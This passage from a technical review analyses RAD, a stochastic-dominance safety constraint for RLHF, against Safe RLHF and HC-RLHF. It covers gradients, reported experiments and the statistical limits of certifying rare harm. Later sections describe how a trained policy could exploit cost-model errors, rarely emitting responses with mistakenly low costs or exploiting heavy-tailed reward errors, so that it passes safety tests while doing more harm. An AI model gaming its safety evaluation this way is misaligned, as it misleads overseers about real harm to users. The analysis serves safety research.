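Raising D's worst cost from 8 to 19 would not change any of RAD's bonuses, because the order of the responses stays the same and 19 is still below the reference's worst cost of 20. Raising it to 800 would put it above 20, and the highest level would stop contributing. Every response is at or below that level and receives 0.1 from it, so every bonus would fall by 0.1. The baseline removes this common shift, so the policy update for a given λ would stay the same.

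The multiplier λ doesn't correct for this either. With a worst cost of 800, D's average cost rises from −12 to 67.2, which would make Safe RLHF raise λ sharply. G only falls from 12 to 10.8, still above κ = 10, so RAD keeps lowering λ.

### Outliers and severity

Ignoring the size of a cost has advantages. The cost model is a learned approximation, so it may give an ordinary response an absurd score. Under Safe RLHF, one mistaken cost of 800 can dominate a batch, while under RAD it has no more influence than any other cost that ranks last. Also, as with policy E earlier, a gap between two high costs may be a poor measure of the difference in actual harm.

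If every quantile is better than the reference's, any increasing rescaling of the costs changes neither the bonuses nor whether dominance holds. Rescaling still affects when λ rises and falls, because κ is measured in cost points.

The disadvantage is that the update can't treat a catastrophe as worse than a minor harm. When D's worst cost is 800, a pair of responses with costs of 3 and 800 gets the same difference in bonus, 0.1, as a pair with costs of −32 and −27. The first pair could be a borderline answer and a catastrophe, while the second is two refusals that differ only in how confident the cost model is about them.

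When the weights average 1, the bonus can't exceed λ, so RAD can offset the extra reward of a very harmful but very helpful response only by raising λ. In the earlier example, a detailed answer to a dangerous question has a reward of 4 and a refusal has a reward of 1. If half of the quantiles lie between the two responses' costs, λ has to exceed 6 before training favors the refusal, and if only a tenth do, λ has to exceed 30, however dangerous the answer is.

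Weighting the tail more heavily only partly makes up for its low density. RAD's exponential weight is 4.3 times as large at the 99% quantile as at the median, but for normally distributed costs, the density there is 15 times lower. Relative to the median, exponentially weighted RAD therefore pushes on the 99% quantile less than ordinary training on average cost does.

Instead of dropping the density from its gradient, RAD could have used a formula that does not contain it. *Policy Gradient Methods for Distortion Risk Measures* (Vijayan and Prashanth, 2021) derives such a formula for a class of risk measures that includes weighted averages of quantiles. The density does not appear because the formula integrates over costs instead of quantile levels. To compute the gradient, one sorts the sampled outcomes and multiplies each level's contribution by the distance to the next outcome. With uniform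 weights, this gives the gradient of the average.

The estimate is biased because it uses the same samples to find the weights and the gradient, but Vijayan and Prashanth prove that its mean squared error shrinks at least as fast as one over the batch size. Their proof requires smooth weights, which rules out CVaR and VaR. Using this estimator in RAD would restore sensitivity to both the severity of costs and outliers. Capping extreme costs could be a compromise.

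### No push from a tail that is worse than the reference

RAD's second weakness comes from G itself, so restoring the density would not remove it. G does not change when a quantile is lowered but stays above the reference's, so gᵢ is zero there. The constraint then contributes nothing to the update at that level until something else brings the quantile back down.

This matters most when the weights ignore everything except the tail. Suppose RAD uses 100 quantile levels with CVaR weights at 0.9, so only the ten highest levels count. If all ten are better than the reference's, the worst response gets a bonus of 0.1, the next-worst 0.2, and so on up to 1 for the rest of the batch. If all ten are worse, every response gets a bonus of zero. G is then also zero, so λ keeps rising, but it has no effect because it multiplies a bonus of zero. The policy is then trained only on the reward and the drift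 penalty, and only the drift penalty keeps it near the reference.

The constraint's gradient is unlikely to vanish at the very start, when the trained policy and the reference are the same model, because sampling noise puts some quantiles below the reference's, and these provide a gradient. It could vanish later if training on reward made the whole tail worse before λ had grown large enough to prevent it. Chance variation between batches might then put a few tail quantiles below the reference's again, but by that time λ could be very large and the correction abrupt. The CVaR runs that Chittepu and colleagues report ended with a much safer tail than the reference's, so the gradient evidently did not stay at zero in those runs.

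Smoothing allows the plan to pair a quantile with reference costs other than its counterpart, including higher ones, but this helps very little at χ = 0.01. Suppose the tail has two levels, with costs of 15 and 20 for the reference and 19.9 and 25 for the trained policy, so the policy is worse at both. The smoothed plan gives the pair of 19.9 and 20 only e^(−5) times the weight of the pair of 19.9 and 15. The lower level therefore gets 0.7% of the gradient it would have if it were better than its counterpart. If its cost were 19 instead of 19.9, the ratio would be e^(−50), or about 2 in 10²².

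The higher level, at 25, gets no gradient, however much smoothing is applied. All of the reference's costs are below it, so every price in its row is zero and stays zero if its cost changes slightly. If the implementation divided the prices by the largest one before applying χ, smoothing would give a gradient to levels further below the reference's worst cost, but still not to levels above it.

A penalty on the violation gap V would act on exactly the levels that do not contribute to G. A direct limit on the chosen risk measure would also act on those levels, because the measure depends on G_w − V_w and therefore keeps its gradient on both sides of the reference.

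### Memory and computation

Chittepu and colleagues trained each RAD model on two NVIDIA A100 processors, while their Safe RLHF runs needed four. They attribute the difference to the critic, a second network that PPO trains alongside the policy to predict how well the policy will do, which serves as the baseline. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a critic is usually about as large as the policy and roughly doubles the memory needed. The critic's errors also affect the policy's updates.

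RAD needs no critic, because the second response to each prompt supplies the baseline. *Back to Basics* (2024) notes that this method spends more time sampling, since it needs several responses per prompt. But Safe RLHF's original experiments already sampled two per prompt, so RAD doesn't have to generate more than they did. RAD still needs the reward model, the cost model and the reference policy. The transport problem adds little overhead, because it involves only a table of N² numbers.

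The saving comes from REINFORCE, not from stochastic dominance. Safe RLHF's constraint would also work with REINFORCE, without a critic, by giving each response a score of r̃ − λc and subtracting the score of the other response to the prompt. This version would be a better baseline for testing RAD, because the published comparison changes both the learning algorithm and the constraint.

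## What the experiments found

In the RAD study, most of the versions that give extra weight to the tail of the cost distribution produced a larger share of safe responses than Safe RLHF, while the unweighted version roughly matched it. The best evidence for RAD is the CVaR-weighted version, which had a much lighter tail than Safe RLHF despite a slightly higher average cost. But RAD and Safe RLHF used different learning algorithms, and the study scored most of the results with the same cost model it used to train the policies.

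### Models and settings

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, Alibaba's three-billion-parameter model, on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. This fine-tuned model was the reference policy. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a dataset in which annotators compared pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harm.

They then trained Safe RLHF and seven versions of RAD, one for each weighting, and reported averages over three random seeds. Both methods used Safe RLHF's code and the same penalty for drifting from the reference. Safe RLHF's limit τ was −10, to match RAD's margin κ of 10.

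Chittepu and colleagues scored responses to the BeaverTails test prompts with the reward and cost models from training. They also tested the models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts covering many kinds of harm, where GPT-4o-mini judged which of two models' responses to each prompt was less harmful. They did not use HarmBench to train or select any model.

### Share of safe responses

The cost model rated 55% of the reference model's responses safe, compared with 93% of Safe RLHF's. The next table shows the percentage of each RAD version's responses that were rated safe and how much lower its costs were than Safe RLHF's. A negative number means RAD's costs were higher, and the figures after ± are standard deviations across seeds.

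| RAD weighting | Share of safe responses | Reduction in average cost vs Safe RLHF | Reduction in weighted risk vs Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.92 ± 0.05 | 7.92 ± 11.23 | 7.92 ± 11.23 |
| VaR | 0.88 ± 0.10 | −66.06 ± 46.66 | −2.95 ± 10.93 |
| CVaR | 0.97 ± 0.00 | −12.54 ± 2.80 | 56.61 ± 10.39 |
| Linear | 0.94 ± 0.03 | −7.33 ± 7.63 | −0.49 ± 11.59 |
| Wang | 0.96 ± 0.00 | 5.74 ± 5.00 | 27.91 ± 14.99 |
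| Power | 0.96 ± 0.01 | −3.50 ± 6.34 | 9.45 ± 8.67 |
| Exponential | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 8.18 ± 11.04 | 22.16 ± 10.04 |

Four of the RAD models produce a clearly higher proportion of safe responses than Safe RLHF. The CVaR version, for example, has 3% unsafe responses, compared with 7% for Safe RLHF. The linear version is ahead by only one point, and the uniform and VaR versions are less safe than Safe RLHF. Chittepu and colleagues write that RAD models "consistently produce a higher proportion of safe responses than the baselines", but their results don't support this for the uniform and VaR versions.

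The uniform version's near-tie is expected from the algebra, since its constraint is no stricter than the matching limit on average cost. Its results also vary a lot between seeds. For example, shares of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.86 would give roughly the reported mean and spread. Tail weighting may therefore help partly by reducing the number of training runs that go badly.

The cost model learned only from rankings, so a share of 97% doesn't mean that people would judge 97% of the responses safe. But one can still compare the models at the same threshold.

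### A lighter tail at a higher average

The last two columns of the table show G − V, first without weights and then with each version's own weights. Five of the seven versions have a lower weighted risk than Safe RLHF.

With only three seeds, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 times the reported spread on either side of the mean. By that standard, only the CVaR version clearly differs from Safe RLHF, and it does so on both measures. The average cost of its worst 10% of responses is 56.61 points lower, but its average cost over all responses is 12.54 points higher. The improvement in the worst 10% alone would lower the overall average by 5.66 points, so the average cost of the other 90% must be about 20 points higher. Most of those responses are safe by the cost model's standard anyway, so the increase probably matters little.

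Neither model dominates the other in the first or second order, because the CVaR version has a higher average cost and Safe RLHF has a worse tail.

Chittepu and colleagues also report how much each version improved on the reference. Subtracting a version's advantage over Safe RLHF gives the improvement that Safe RLHF made on the same risk measure, which the paper doesn't list:

| Risk measure | Safe RLHF's improvement on the reference | Improvement of the RAD version trained for it | Difference |
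|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 139 | 147 | +6% |
| Linear | 136 | 136 | 0% |
| Power | 125 | 134 | +8% |
| Exponential | 123 | 145 | +18% |
| CVaR | 83 | 140 | +68% |
| Wang | 405 | 433 | +7% |
| VaR | 21 | 18 | −14% |

Safe RLHF, which limits the average cost, improved the average by 139 points but the worst tenth by only 83. Comparing rows assumes that the first five weights average 1 in the evaluation, as they do in their formulas. The percentages don't depend on this assumption, because both numbers in a row use the same weight.

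### The unexplained cost scale

These improvements are hard to reconcile with the settings. If the reference's average cost is about 0 and Safe RLHF lowers it by about 139 points, the result is far below the limit of −10, and little in the training would push costs that low. The RAD versions are similarly far beyond κ = 10.

One possible explanation is that the evaluation added up the quantile differences without dividing by the number of quantiles. With 14 quantile levels, a total of 139 would be an average of 9.9 points, almost exactly what the constraint required. But Chittepu and colleagues don't give the number of levels, so this is only a guess.

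The scale looks stranger beside the same group's July 2026 paper on inference-time alignment. There, Chittepu and colleagues set Safe RLHF's limit to 0.8 for Qwen2.5-3B, which was again fine-tuned on Alpaca and used with a cost model trained on BeaverTails. They used a limit of −4 for Llama-3.2-3B, but the fine-tuned Qwen model needed a more permissive one. When they chose among 20 sampled responses from Llama-3.2-3B, the average cost ranged only from −3.5 to −4.5, even with a very large λ. Different cost models can use different scales, but a drop of 139 points would be enormous on this one.

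The fairness of the comparison depends partly on whether the reported numbers are averages or totals. If they are averages, every model satisfied its constraint by a wide margin, and matching κ = 10 with τ = −10 did little to make the comparison fairer. If they are totals, the matched constraints may have been active throughout.

### Helpfulness

Chittepu and colleagues compared helpfulness by counting how often one model's response to a prompt got a higher reward than the other's. All RAD versions won most comparisons against the reference model. Against Safe RLHF, the uniform, Wang, power and exponential versions were about even, while the VaR, CVaR and linear versions won less often.

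The CVaR version therefore seems to trade some helpfulness for a lighter tail, which Chittepu and colleagues suggest may be worthwhile in medicine or law. The exponential version is better evidence of an improvement without that trade-off, because it gave more safe responses than Safe RLHF and was about as helpful. Its responses were safe 98% of the time when their reward was higher than Safe RLHF's and 94% when it was lower, so the higher rewards don't seem to come from complying with harmful requests.

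When Safe RLHF's response had a higher reward than the reference's, it was safe 96% of the time. When it had a lower reward, it was safe 61% of the time. Overall, 93% of its responses were safe, which implies that about nine in ten had the higher reward. The remaining tenth contained roughly half of its unsafe responses, and in those cases training had made the response less helpful without making it safe. When the CVaR version's response had a lower reward than the reference's, it was safe 92% of the time.

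### HarmBench

The HarmBench results are less favorable to RAD. This table gives the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4o-mini judged each RAD version less harmful than the other model (a win), equally harmful, or more harmful:

| RAD weighting | Win vs Safe RLHF | Tie | Loss | Win / tie / loss vs reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 38.0 ± 6.9 | 22.2 ± 15.0 | 39.8 ± 8.4 | 67.1 / 7.8 / 25.1 |
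| VaR | 39.6 ± 10.6 | 28.6 ± 16.8 | 31.8 ± 9.7 | 76.6 / 10.6 / 12.7 |
| CVaR | 28.6 ± 7.8 | 46.5 ± 2.1 | 24.9 ± 6.6 | 72.9 / 15.7 / 11.4 |
| Linear | 34.2 ± 2.8 | 37.0 ± 12.8 | 28.9 ± 13.4 | 75.3 / 12.3 / 12.4 |
| Wang | 24.7 ± 1.7 | 49.7 ± 7.4 | 25.5 ± 8.1 | 67.3 / 13.4 / 19.3 |
| Power | 30.4 ± 2.0 | 48.9 ± 1.1 | 20.7 ± 2.7 | 71.0 / 14.8 / 14.1 |
| Exponential | 28.0 ± 6.1 | 52.2 ± 7.0 | 19.9 ± 2.2 | 74.7 / 12.6 / 12.7 |

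Safe RLHF's own result against the reference was 68.1% wins, 20.4% ties and 11.5% losses.

Five of the seven versions beat Safe RLHF more often than they lost to it. The power version had the largest margin, 9.7 points, followed by the exponential version with 8.1. Because wins, ties and losses add up to 100%, their reported spreads imply a spread of 4.6 points for the power version's margin and 5.9 for the exponential version's. With three seeds, neither margin is clearly above zero, and the other versions' margins are even less certain.

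The uniform and Wang versions lost slightly more often than they won, and they had the lowest win rates against the reference. They also put the least weight on the worst tenth of responses, with 10% of the total for uniform and 14% for Wang, whose figure is low because of the error in its formula. This supports the idea that tail weighting helps, but seven noisy results are too few to establish it.

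The best weighting differs between the two tests. The VaR version has the lowest share of safe responses on BeaverTails but one of the better margins on HarmBench. The CVaR version did best on BeaverTails but comes fifth on HarmBench. The tests use different prompts and different judges, so it is unclear which of these explains the change in ranking.

GPT-4o-mini may also have rewarded general quality when judging safety. In the July paper, Chittepu and colleagues asked it to rate responses from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for scores from two public models trained separately for helpfulness and harm. Chittepu and colleagues recommend the public models for measuring the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. On HarmBench, GPT-4o-mini only had to pick the less harmful response, which may reduce the problem.

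### Separating the constraint from the optimizer

No run combined Safe RLHF's constraint with REINFORCE or RAD's constraint with PPO, so any difference between the two methods could come from the choice of REINFORCE or PPO alone. Dong and colleagues' study of agents was better controlled because it compared TAP with two other methods from the GRPO family.

Comparisons between RAD versions don't have this problem, since they all used the same algorithm. The Wang, power, exponential and CVaR versions all produced more safe responses than the uniform version, so any real gain seems to come from weighting the tail rather than from replacing the average with unweighted G. But the runs tested RAD's rank-based update, which differs from the exact gradient of a dominance constraint.

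The experiments also lack a comparison with Safe RLHF under a stricter limit. Work on simulated robots shows that a stricter limit is sometimes enough to control the cost of the worst episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) studied tasks in which an agent should keep its total cost in an episode at or below 25. On two locomotion tasks, ordinary methods trained with a lower limit on average cost brought the average of the worst 10% of episodes within 25 while keeping a high return. Methods that targeted the tail did the same.

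In navigation tasks with many hazards, by contrast, neither approach worked. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraint, including two based on CVaR. On one of these tasks, the return fell towards zero, yet the worst 10% of episodes still had an average cost above about 130. Their explanation is that the tail can be controlled when the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. For language models, a tail constraint might therefore work well on questions with a safe and useful answer but reduce helpfulness much more where the only safe response is a refusal.

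The RAD paper also discusses HC-RLHF but doesn't include it as a baseline in the experiments. Chittepu and colleagues introduced HC-RLHF, which tests a trained model on held-out data before release, in 2025 and found it both more helpful and more harmless than Safe RLHF.

### Measuring the tail more directly

Both methods could exploit errors in the cost model used to evaluate them, but not necessarily to the same extent. An independent cost model would allow a better evaluation. The July paper used one, a public model with seven billion parameters, on 1,024 BeaverTails prompts. It found that Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, but it did not test RAD.

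The RAD results are also weak evidence about very rare harm. The share of safe responses and the wins on HarmBench don't account for severity, and the CVaR figure averages over the worst tenth of responses. A model could have the reported improvement in CVaR and still be worse than the reference in its worst one response in 1,000. The paper doesn't report V separately, so readers can't tell whether any RAD model dominates the reference.

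Tetteh and Fleming ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and reported the average cost of all the episodes and of the ten worst. One policy averaged 19, within the limit of 25, but its ten worst episodes averaged 139. Experiments on language models could similarly report the average cost of the worst 10%, 1% and 0.1% of responses, with enough samples to estimate them.

Counting severe harms separately would also help, since a high cost may only reflect the cost model's confidence that a response is harmful, rather than the severity of the harm. PKU-SafeRLHF, a preference dataset that *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) uses for safety training, labels each harmful response with one of three severity levels. Researchers could use such labels to check whether a method reduces the worst harms or mainly the mild ones.

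No independent replication of RAD appears to exist so far. A related paper, *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes how to train a single model whose degree of risk aversion the user can choose when running it, whereas RAD needs a new model for each weighting. The method maximizes the average reward of the worst responses to each prompt and has no separate cost constraint. In tests on models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable model performed about as well as models trained for one level of risk aversion.

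## What can be guaranteed about rare harm

Showing that a trained policy is safer than its reference at every level of cost requires choosing prompts, sampling responses from both policies and scoring them with a cost model. Each step can undermine the result, and so can an unsafe reference. Sampling limits the guarantee most, because rare harm seldom appears in samples of a practical size.

### What a clean sample rules out

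A harm that occurs once in 10,000 responses is absent from 1,000 samples about 90% of the time. Still, a sample with no harmful responses gives a statistical upper bound on the rate of harm. If each response is harmful with probability p, the chance that n responses are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is 3, so after n harmless responses we can say with 95% confidence that p is at most 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 1,000 harmless responses the bound is 0.3%, and lowering it to one in 10,000 takes 30,000.

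The rule is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a probability, which also works when some of the sampled responses are harmful. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the interval to the probability of a harmful response to a single prompt. The paper divides the allowed error between a lower and an upper bound, which raises the upper bound for a sample with no harmful responses from 3/n to about 3.7/n.

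Dominance is harder to establish because it has to hold at every threshold at once. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz bound covers all thresholds together. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distribution function of n samples differs from the true one nowhere by more than:

ε = √(log(2/δ) / (2n))

With 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, ε is about 1.4 percentage points. This margin is the same in the tail as in the middle, so the samples give no upper limit for quantiles above 98.6%, however mild the sampled costs are. Bounding the 99.99% quantile would take about 180 million samples. When two policies are compared, both have a margin of error, so the trained policy has to exceed each threshold about 2.7 points less often than the reference. This is impossible wherever the reference exceeds the threshold less than 2.7% of the time.

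A better test can improve on this, but no test can certify the far tail. Suppose a policy dominates the reference, and one in a million of its responses is replaced with one that has a higher cost than any response the reference produces. The altered policy no longer dominates, but 10,000 samples from it have a 99% chance of containing no such response. Any test that usually certifies the original policy from that many samples will therefore usually certify the altered one too.

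*Models for the assessment of treatment improvement* (2016) tests an approximate stochastic ordering, which need only hold after a small share of each distribution is set aside. This is reasonable for comparing medical treatments across a population, but when harm is rare, the share set aside could include the harmful outcomes.

### The held-out test in HC-RLHF

HC-RLHF, which Chittepu and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a statistical test to Safe RLHF:

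1. Split the prompts into a training set and a held-out set.
2. Train the policy for reward, but require that the average cost plus K standard deviations be at most τ.
3. Sample responses to the m held-out prompts and compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost. The bound is the sample average plus t · s/√m, where s is the sample standard deviation and t comes from Student's t-distribution.
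4. Return the policy if this bound is at most τ. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and the developer can fall back on an earlier model.

The constraint in step 2 is deliberately pessimistic so that the policy is likely to pass the test. Training checks the constraint repeatedly on the same data, so a policy could otherwise meet it by luck. For a 90% confidence level, batches of 64 responses and 4,000 held-out prompts, the formula gives a K of about 0.69.

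This pessimism also penalizes spread. Policy A from the earlier examples has nine costs of −20 and one of 60, so its average is −12 and its standard deviation is 24. Its pessimistic cost is therefore about 4.5, which exceeds a limit of 0, while B and D pass.

However, the final test certifies only the average cost. With 4,000 held-out responses, the upper confidence bound on A's average cost would be about −11.5, so A would pass even with τ at −10, although one in ten of its responses has a cost of 60.

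Chittepu and colleagues prove that HC-RLHF has at most a δ probability of returning a policy whose average cost exceeds τ, assuming that the sample average follows a normal distribution. Rare extreme costs break that assumption. Suppose τ is 0, and one in 10,000 of a policy's responses costs 200,000 while the rest cost about −12. The policy is unsafe because its true average cost is 8, but 67% of held-out samples of 4,000 responses contain no extreme response and pass the test. The chance of returning an unsafe policy is therefore at least 67%, whatever δ is.

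Hoeffding's inequality, which Chittepu and colleagues offer as an alternative, does not assume normality, but it requires the costs to lie in a fixed range, and its margin grows in proportion to that range. In this example the margin would be about 3,400 points, so the policy would fail the test, as would any safe policy scored on the same range.

Chittepu and colleagues used Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B in their experiments. To check the guarantee, they ran HC-RLHF 30 times on the smallest model, with resampled sets of 1,000 prompts, τ at 0 and δ at 10%. No run returned an unsafe policy. If the runs were independent, this result would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, only just supporting the guaranteed 10% limit, but resampled runs aren't fully independent.

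They also tried five limits on Llama3.2-3B, with 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 held-out ones. In a single run for each limit, HC-RLHF met every limit from 0 down to −12, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. The extra caution didn't make the responses less helpful. When both methods gave safe responses, HC-RLHF's had the higher reward 70% of the time for Llama3.2-3B and 92% of the time for Qwen2.5-3B.

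### What a test for dominance would need

A common kind of test takes dominance as the null hypothesis and rejects it only if the data contradict it. *Estimation of distributional effects of treatment and control under selection on observables* (2019) describes one that builds a confidence region for the difference between two distribution functions and rejects dominance if no difference in the region is compatible with it. A smaller sample gives a wider region, so a policy passes more easily when it has been tested on less data.

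A safety test should treat the constraint as violated until the data show otherwise. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) does this for almost stochastic dominance, using the null hypothesis that the violation exceeds a tolerance. But the error rates of its tests rely on a normal approximation for large samples, which is least reliable when the tail is heavy.

Exact bounds avoid the approximation. A test in the style of HC-RLHF could work as follows:

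1. Fix a small number of cost thresholds before sampling.
2. Sample held-out responses from both policies.
3. At each threshold, compute an upper bound on how often the trained policy exceeds it and a lower bound on how often the reference does. Divide the allowed error among all the bounds.
4. Pass the policy if its upper bound is at or below the reference's lower bound at every threshold.

With ten thresholds and a total error of 5%, each of the 20 bounds can have a 0.25% chance of being wrong. Suppose 1% of the reference's responses exceed some threshold, so that 10,000 samples contain about 100 such responses. To be certified as no worse at that threshold, the trained policy can have at most about 50 in the same number of samples, roughly half the reference's count.

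If the reference policy exceeds a cost threshold once in 10,000 responses, the test needs about 150,000 samples from each policy, even if the trained policy never exceeds that threshold. For thresholds above the highest cost in the reference's sample, the lower bound on how often the reference exceeds them is zero, so no trained policy can pass. At those thresholds, a direct limit on how often such costs may occur has to replace the comparison.

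### Estimating harm that is too rare to sample

Developers can assess rarer harms if they accept estimates in place of guarantees. Importance sampling, for example, draws responses from an altered, less safe version of the model. It then weights each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, which corrects for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used this method to estimate probabilities of harm near one in 10,000 from 500 samples per prompt.

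*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates probabilities as low as one in a billion by adjusting a model's weights until the rare event becomes common. The paper tests this method on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, using events whose true probabilities could be established independently. On GPT-2, for events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of the estimates typically fell within a factor of 16 of the truth. Each estimate used 128 samples, drawn after the model had been altered.

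In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model rather than an altered one. They keep shifting the sampling effort to the partial responses that look most likely to end in the rare event.

Importance sampling can understate a risk without warning. If the altered model almost never produces one kind of harmful response that the original can give, a finite sample will probably miss it. Nazeri and colleagues get a firmer result by searching for harmful responses to a prompt and adding up their exact probabilities. The total is a lower bound on the true probability of harm, because finding more harmful responses could only increase it. This method can therefore prove that a model is at least that dangerous, but not that harm is rare.

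These methods all take the prompt as given. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast what happens as a model receives more prompts:

1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability p that the model shows the unwanted behavior.
2. Convert it to the score −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between them and the logarithm of how rare such a score is among the prompts.
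4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. Across all tests of this kind, 34% of forecasts were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little compute but leaves out every other wording of the same instructions.

A developer could use forecasts like these to detect that a new policy has a much worse tail than the old one. The forecasts can't certify dominance when the two tails are close, because a tenfold error in either forecast can change which tail looks worse.

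### When the score is wrong

More samples improve the estimate of the cost distribution, but they don't make cost a more accurate measure of harm. Some harmless responses receive high costs and some harmful ones receive low costs, and these two errors affect a tail constraint differently.

Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words. For example, it rated as unsafe a response that told a novelist to call a locksmith instead of picking a lock. They also found that the cost model classified only 94 of Safe RLHF's responses to 1,000 prompts as safe, although human experts confirmed that at least 714 were safe.

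Pandit and colleagues' result probably overstates the usual error. They were promoting a rival cost model, their prompts included many jailbreaks and sensitive terms, and Dai and colleagues reported much higher accuracy, between 85% and 96%. But if harmless responses do fill much of the high-cost tail, a constraint that weights the tail heavily will mostly train the model to avoid certain words.

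Harmful responses that are assigned low costs are a greater danger, because no weighting of the upper quantiles affects them. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied Jev, a commercial safety classifier that gives the probability that a response is harmful. On a public test set, Jev confidently rated 30 of the 267 harmful responses as safe, but never confidently rated a safe response as harmful. Llama-Guard-3, an open classifier, missed 15 of the same 30, whereas it would have missed about three if the two classifiers' errors were independent. Checking one classifier with another therefore catches fewer harmful responses than their separate error rates suggest.

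Lee and colleagues then trained language models with Jev's probabilities as the safety reward. In the main run on Llama-3.1-8B, confidently missed harm fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts, according to a separate classifier. In most runs, the harm that Jev could detect fell faster, so missed harm became a larger share of the remaining harm. When they rounded Jev's probability to a yes-or-no reward, missed harm rose by 1.5 percentage points in one run and 1.7 in the other.

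A human audit suggests that the absolute levels are lower. Annotators judged only 13.3% of a sample of the suspected misses to be harmful, and they often disagreed with one another. But two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught only one of the ten confidently passed responses that the annotators labeled harmful.

In RAD, responses like these would fall in the safest quantiles. A policy that produced them more often would lower its measured costs at every quantile while doing more harm, and would pass any dominance test based on the same cost model.

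Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors in a reward are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy and being no more useful. It does this by very rarely giving a response with an enormous mistaken reward. The penalty for drift stays small because the probabilities barely change. The two reward models they examined appeared to have light tails, so the result is mainly a warning about future models.

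The same thing could happen with costs. Suppose one response in 1,000 gets a mistaken cost of −20,000. This lowers the average cost by about 20 points, enough to satisfy the constraints of both Safe RLHF and unweighted RAD at the limits used in the RAD experiments. Even if the reference would give that response only once in a million, the KL divergence is below 0.007. True dominance and a CVaR-weighted constraint resist this better than a limit on the average does, because a few absurdly low costs don't lower the upper quantiles.

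Other work also finds that errors matter most where optimization pushes the policy. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) traces the over-optimization of rewards mainly to errors among the highest-scoring responses. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies the practice of sampling n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. If wrong answers score lower on average but vary more, a larger n helps at first and then hurts. For normally distributed scores, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about:

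n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n is only about 7.

A safety constraint pushes the policy towards low-cost responses, which would include harmful ones mistakenly given low scores. Human reviewers should therefore check a sample of the low-cost responses as well as the high-cost ones.

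### Choosing the reference

Dominance over an unsafe reference guarantees little, even with a perfect cost model and unlimited samples. In the RAD experiments, the cost model classified 45% of the reference's responses as unsafe. Chittepu and colleagues use the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference by default, which is convenient because training already keeps a copy of it for the drift penalty.

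But the drift penalty and RAD's constraint can use different references. The penalty needs a model that gives each response a probability, while the constraint needs only a list of cost quantiles. These could come from a safer model, such as one trained with Safe RLHF, or a developer could write down a target distribution in which, for example, 99% of responses cost no more than 0 and 99.99% cost no more than 5. Dominance over such a target amounts to an absolute limit at each cost threshold.

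A policy that refuses everything would be a very strict reference, and probably an unusable one. To dominate it, a policy that answers questions would need costs no higher than those of plain refusals at every quantile.

The current release is a more natural baseline, but it allows safety to erode. If the test tolerates an increase of half a percentage point in the share of unsafe responses, ten releases in a row could each pass against the one before and together raise that share by five points. A fixed absolute limit prevents this. It also fits the reason for caring about harm, since the person harmed is no better off because an older model was worse.

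The case for a relative constraint is mostly practical. An absolute limit on cost needs a scale with a meaningful zero, which a cost model trained only on rankings lacks, whereas dominance doesn't depend on where zero is. The absolute limit could instead apply to labels. People would label held-out responses as severely harmful or not, and the developer would use the exact binomial bound to bound the rate of severe harm. The developer could then use the relative comparison for the ordinary range of costs, where samples are plentiful, and the absolute limit for severe harm.

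### Pooling over prompts

RAD compares costs pooled over all prompts, so the comparison doesn't depend on which prompt each cost came from. Suppose two prompts are equally common. The reference's responses to them cost −10 and 10, and the trained policy's cost 9 and −11. Sorted, the reference's costs are −10 and 10 and the trained policy's are −11 and 9, so the trained policy is one point better at both quantiles and dominates. Yet its response to the first prompt has gone from safe to unsafe. Even true dominance therefore still allows safety compensation when it compares pooled costs.

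One might accept the exchange if the two prompts stayed equally common. But if the first prompt becomes more frequent after release, the order of the two policies reverses:

| Share of the first prompt | Average cost, reference | Average cost, trained | Unsafe responses, reference | Unsafe responses, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −1 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | −8 | 7 | 10% | 90% |

Requiring dominance for each prompt separately would prevent this. For every prompt x and threshold t, the probability that the response to x has a cost above t must be no higher under the trained policy than under the reference policy. The pooled probability is an average of these probabilities, weighted by how common each prompt is, so dominance for each prompt implies pooled dominance under any mix of prompts. Conversely, pooled dominance under every mix implies dominance for each prompt, because a mix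 can consist of a single prompt.

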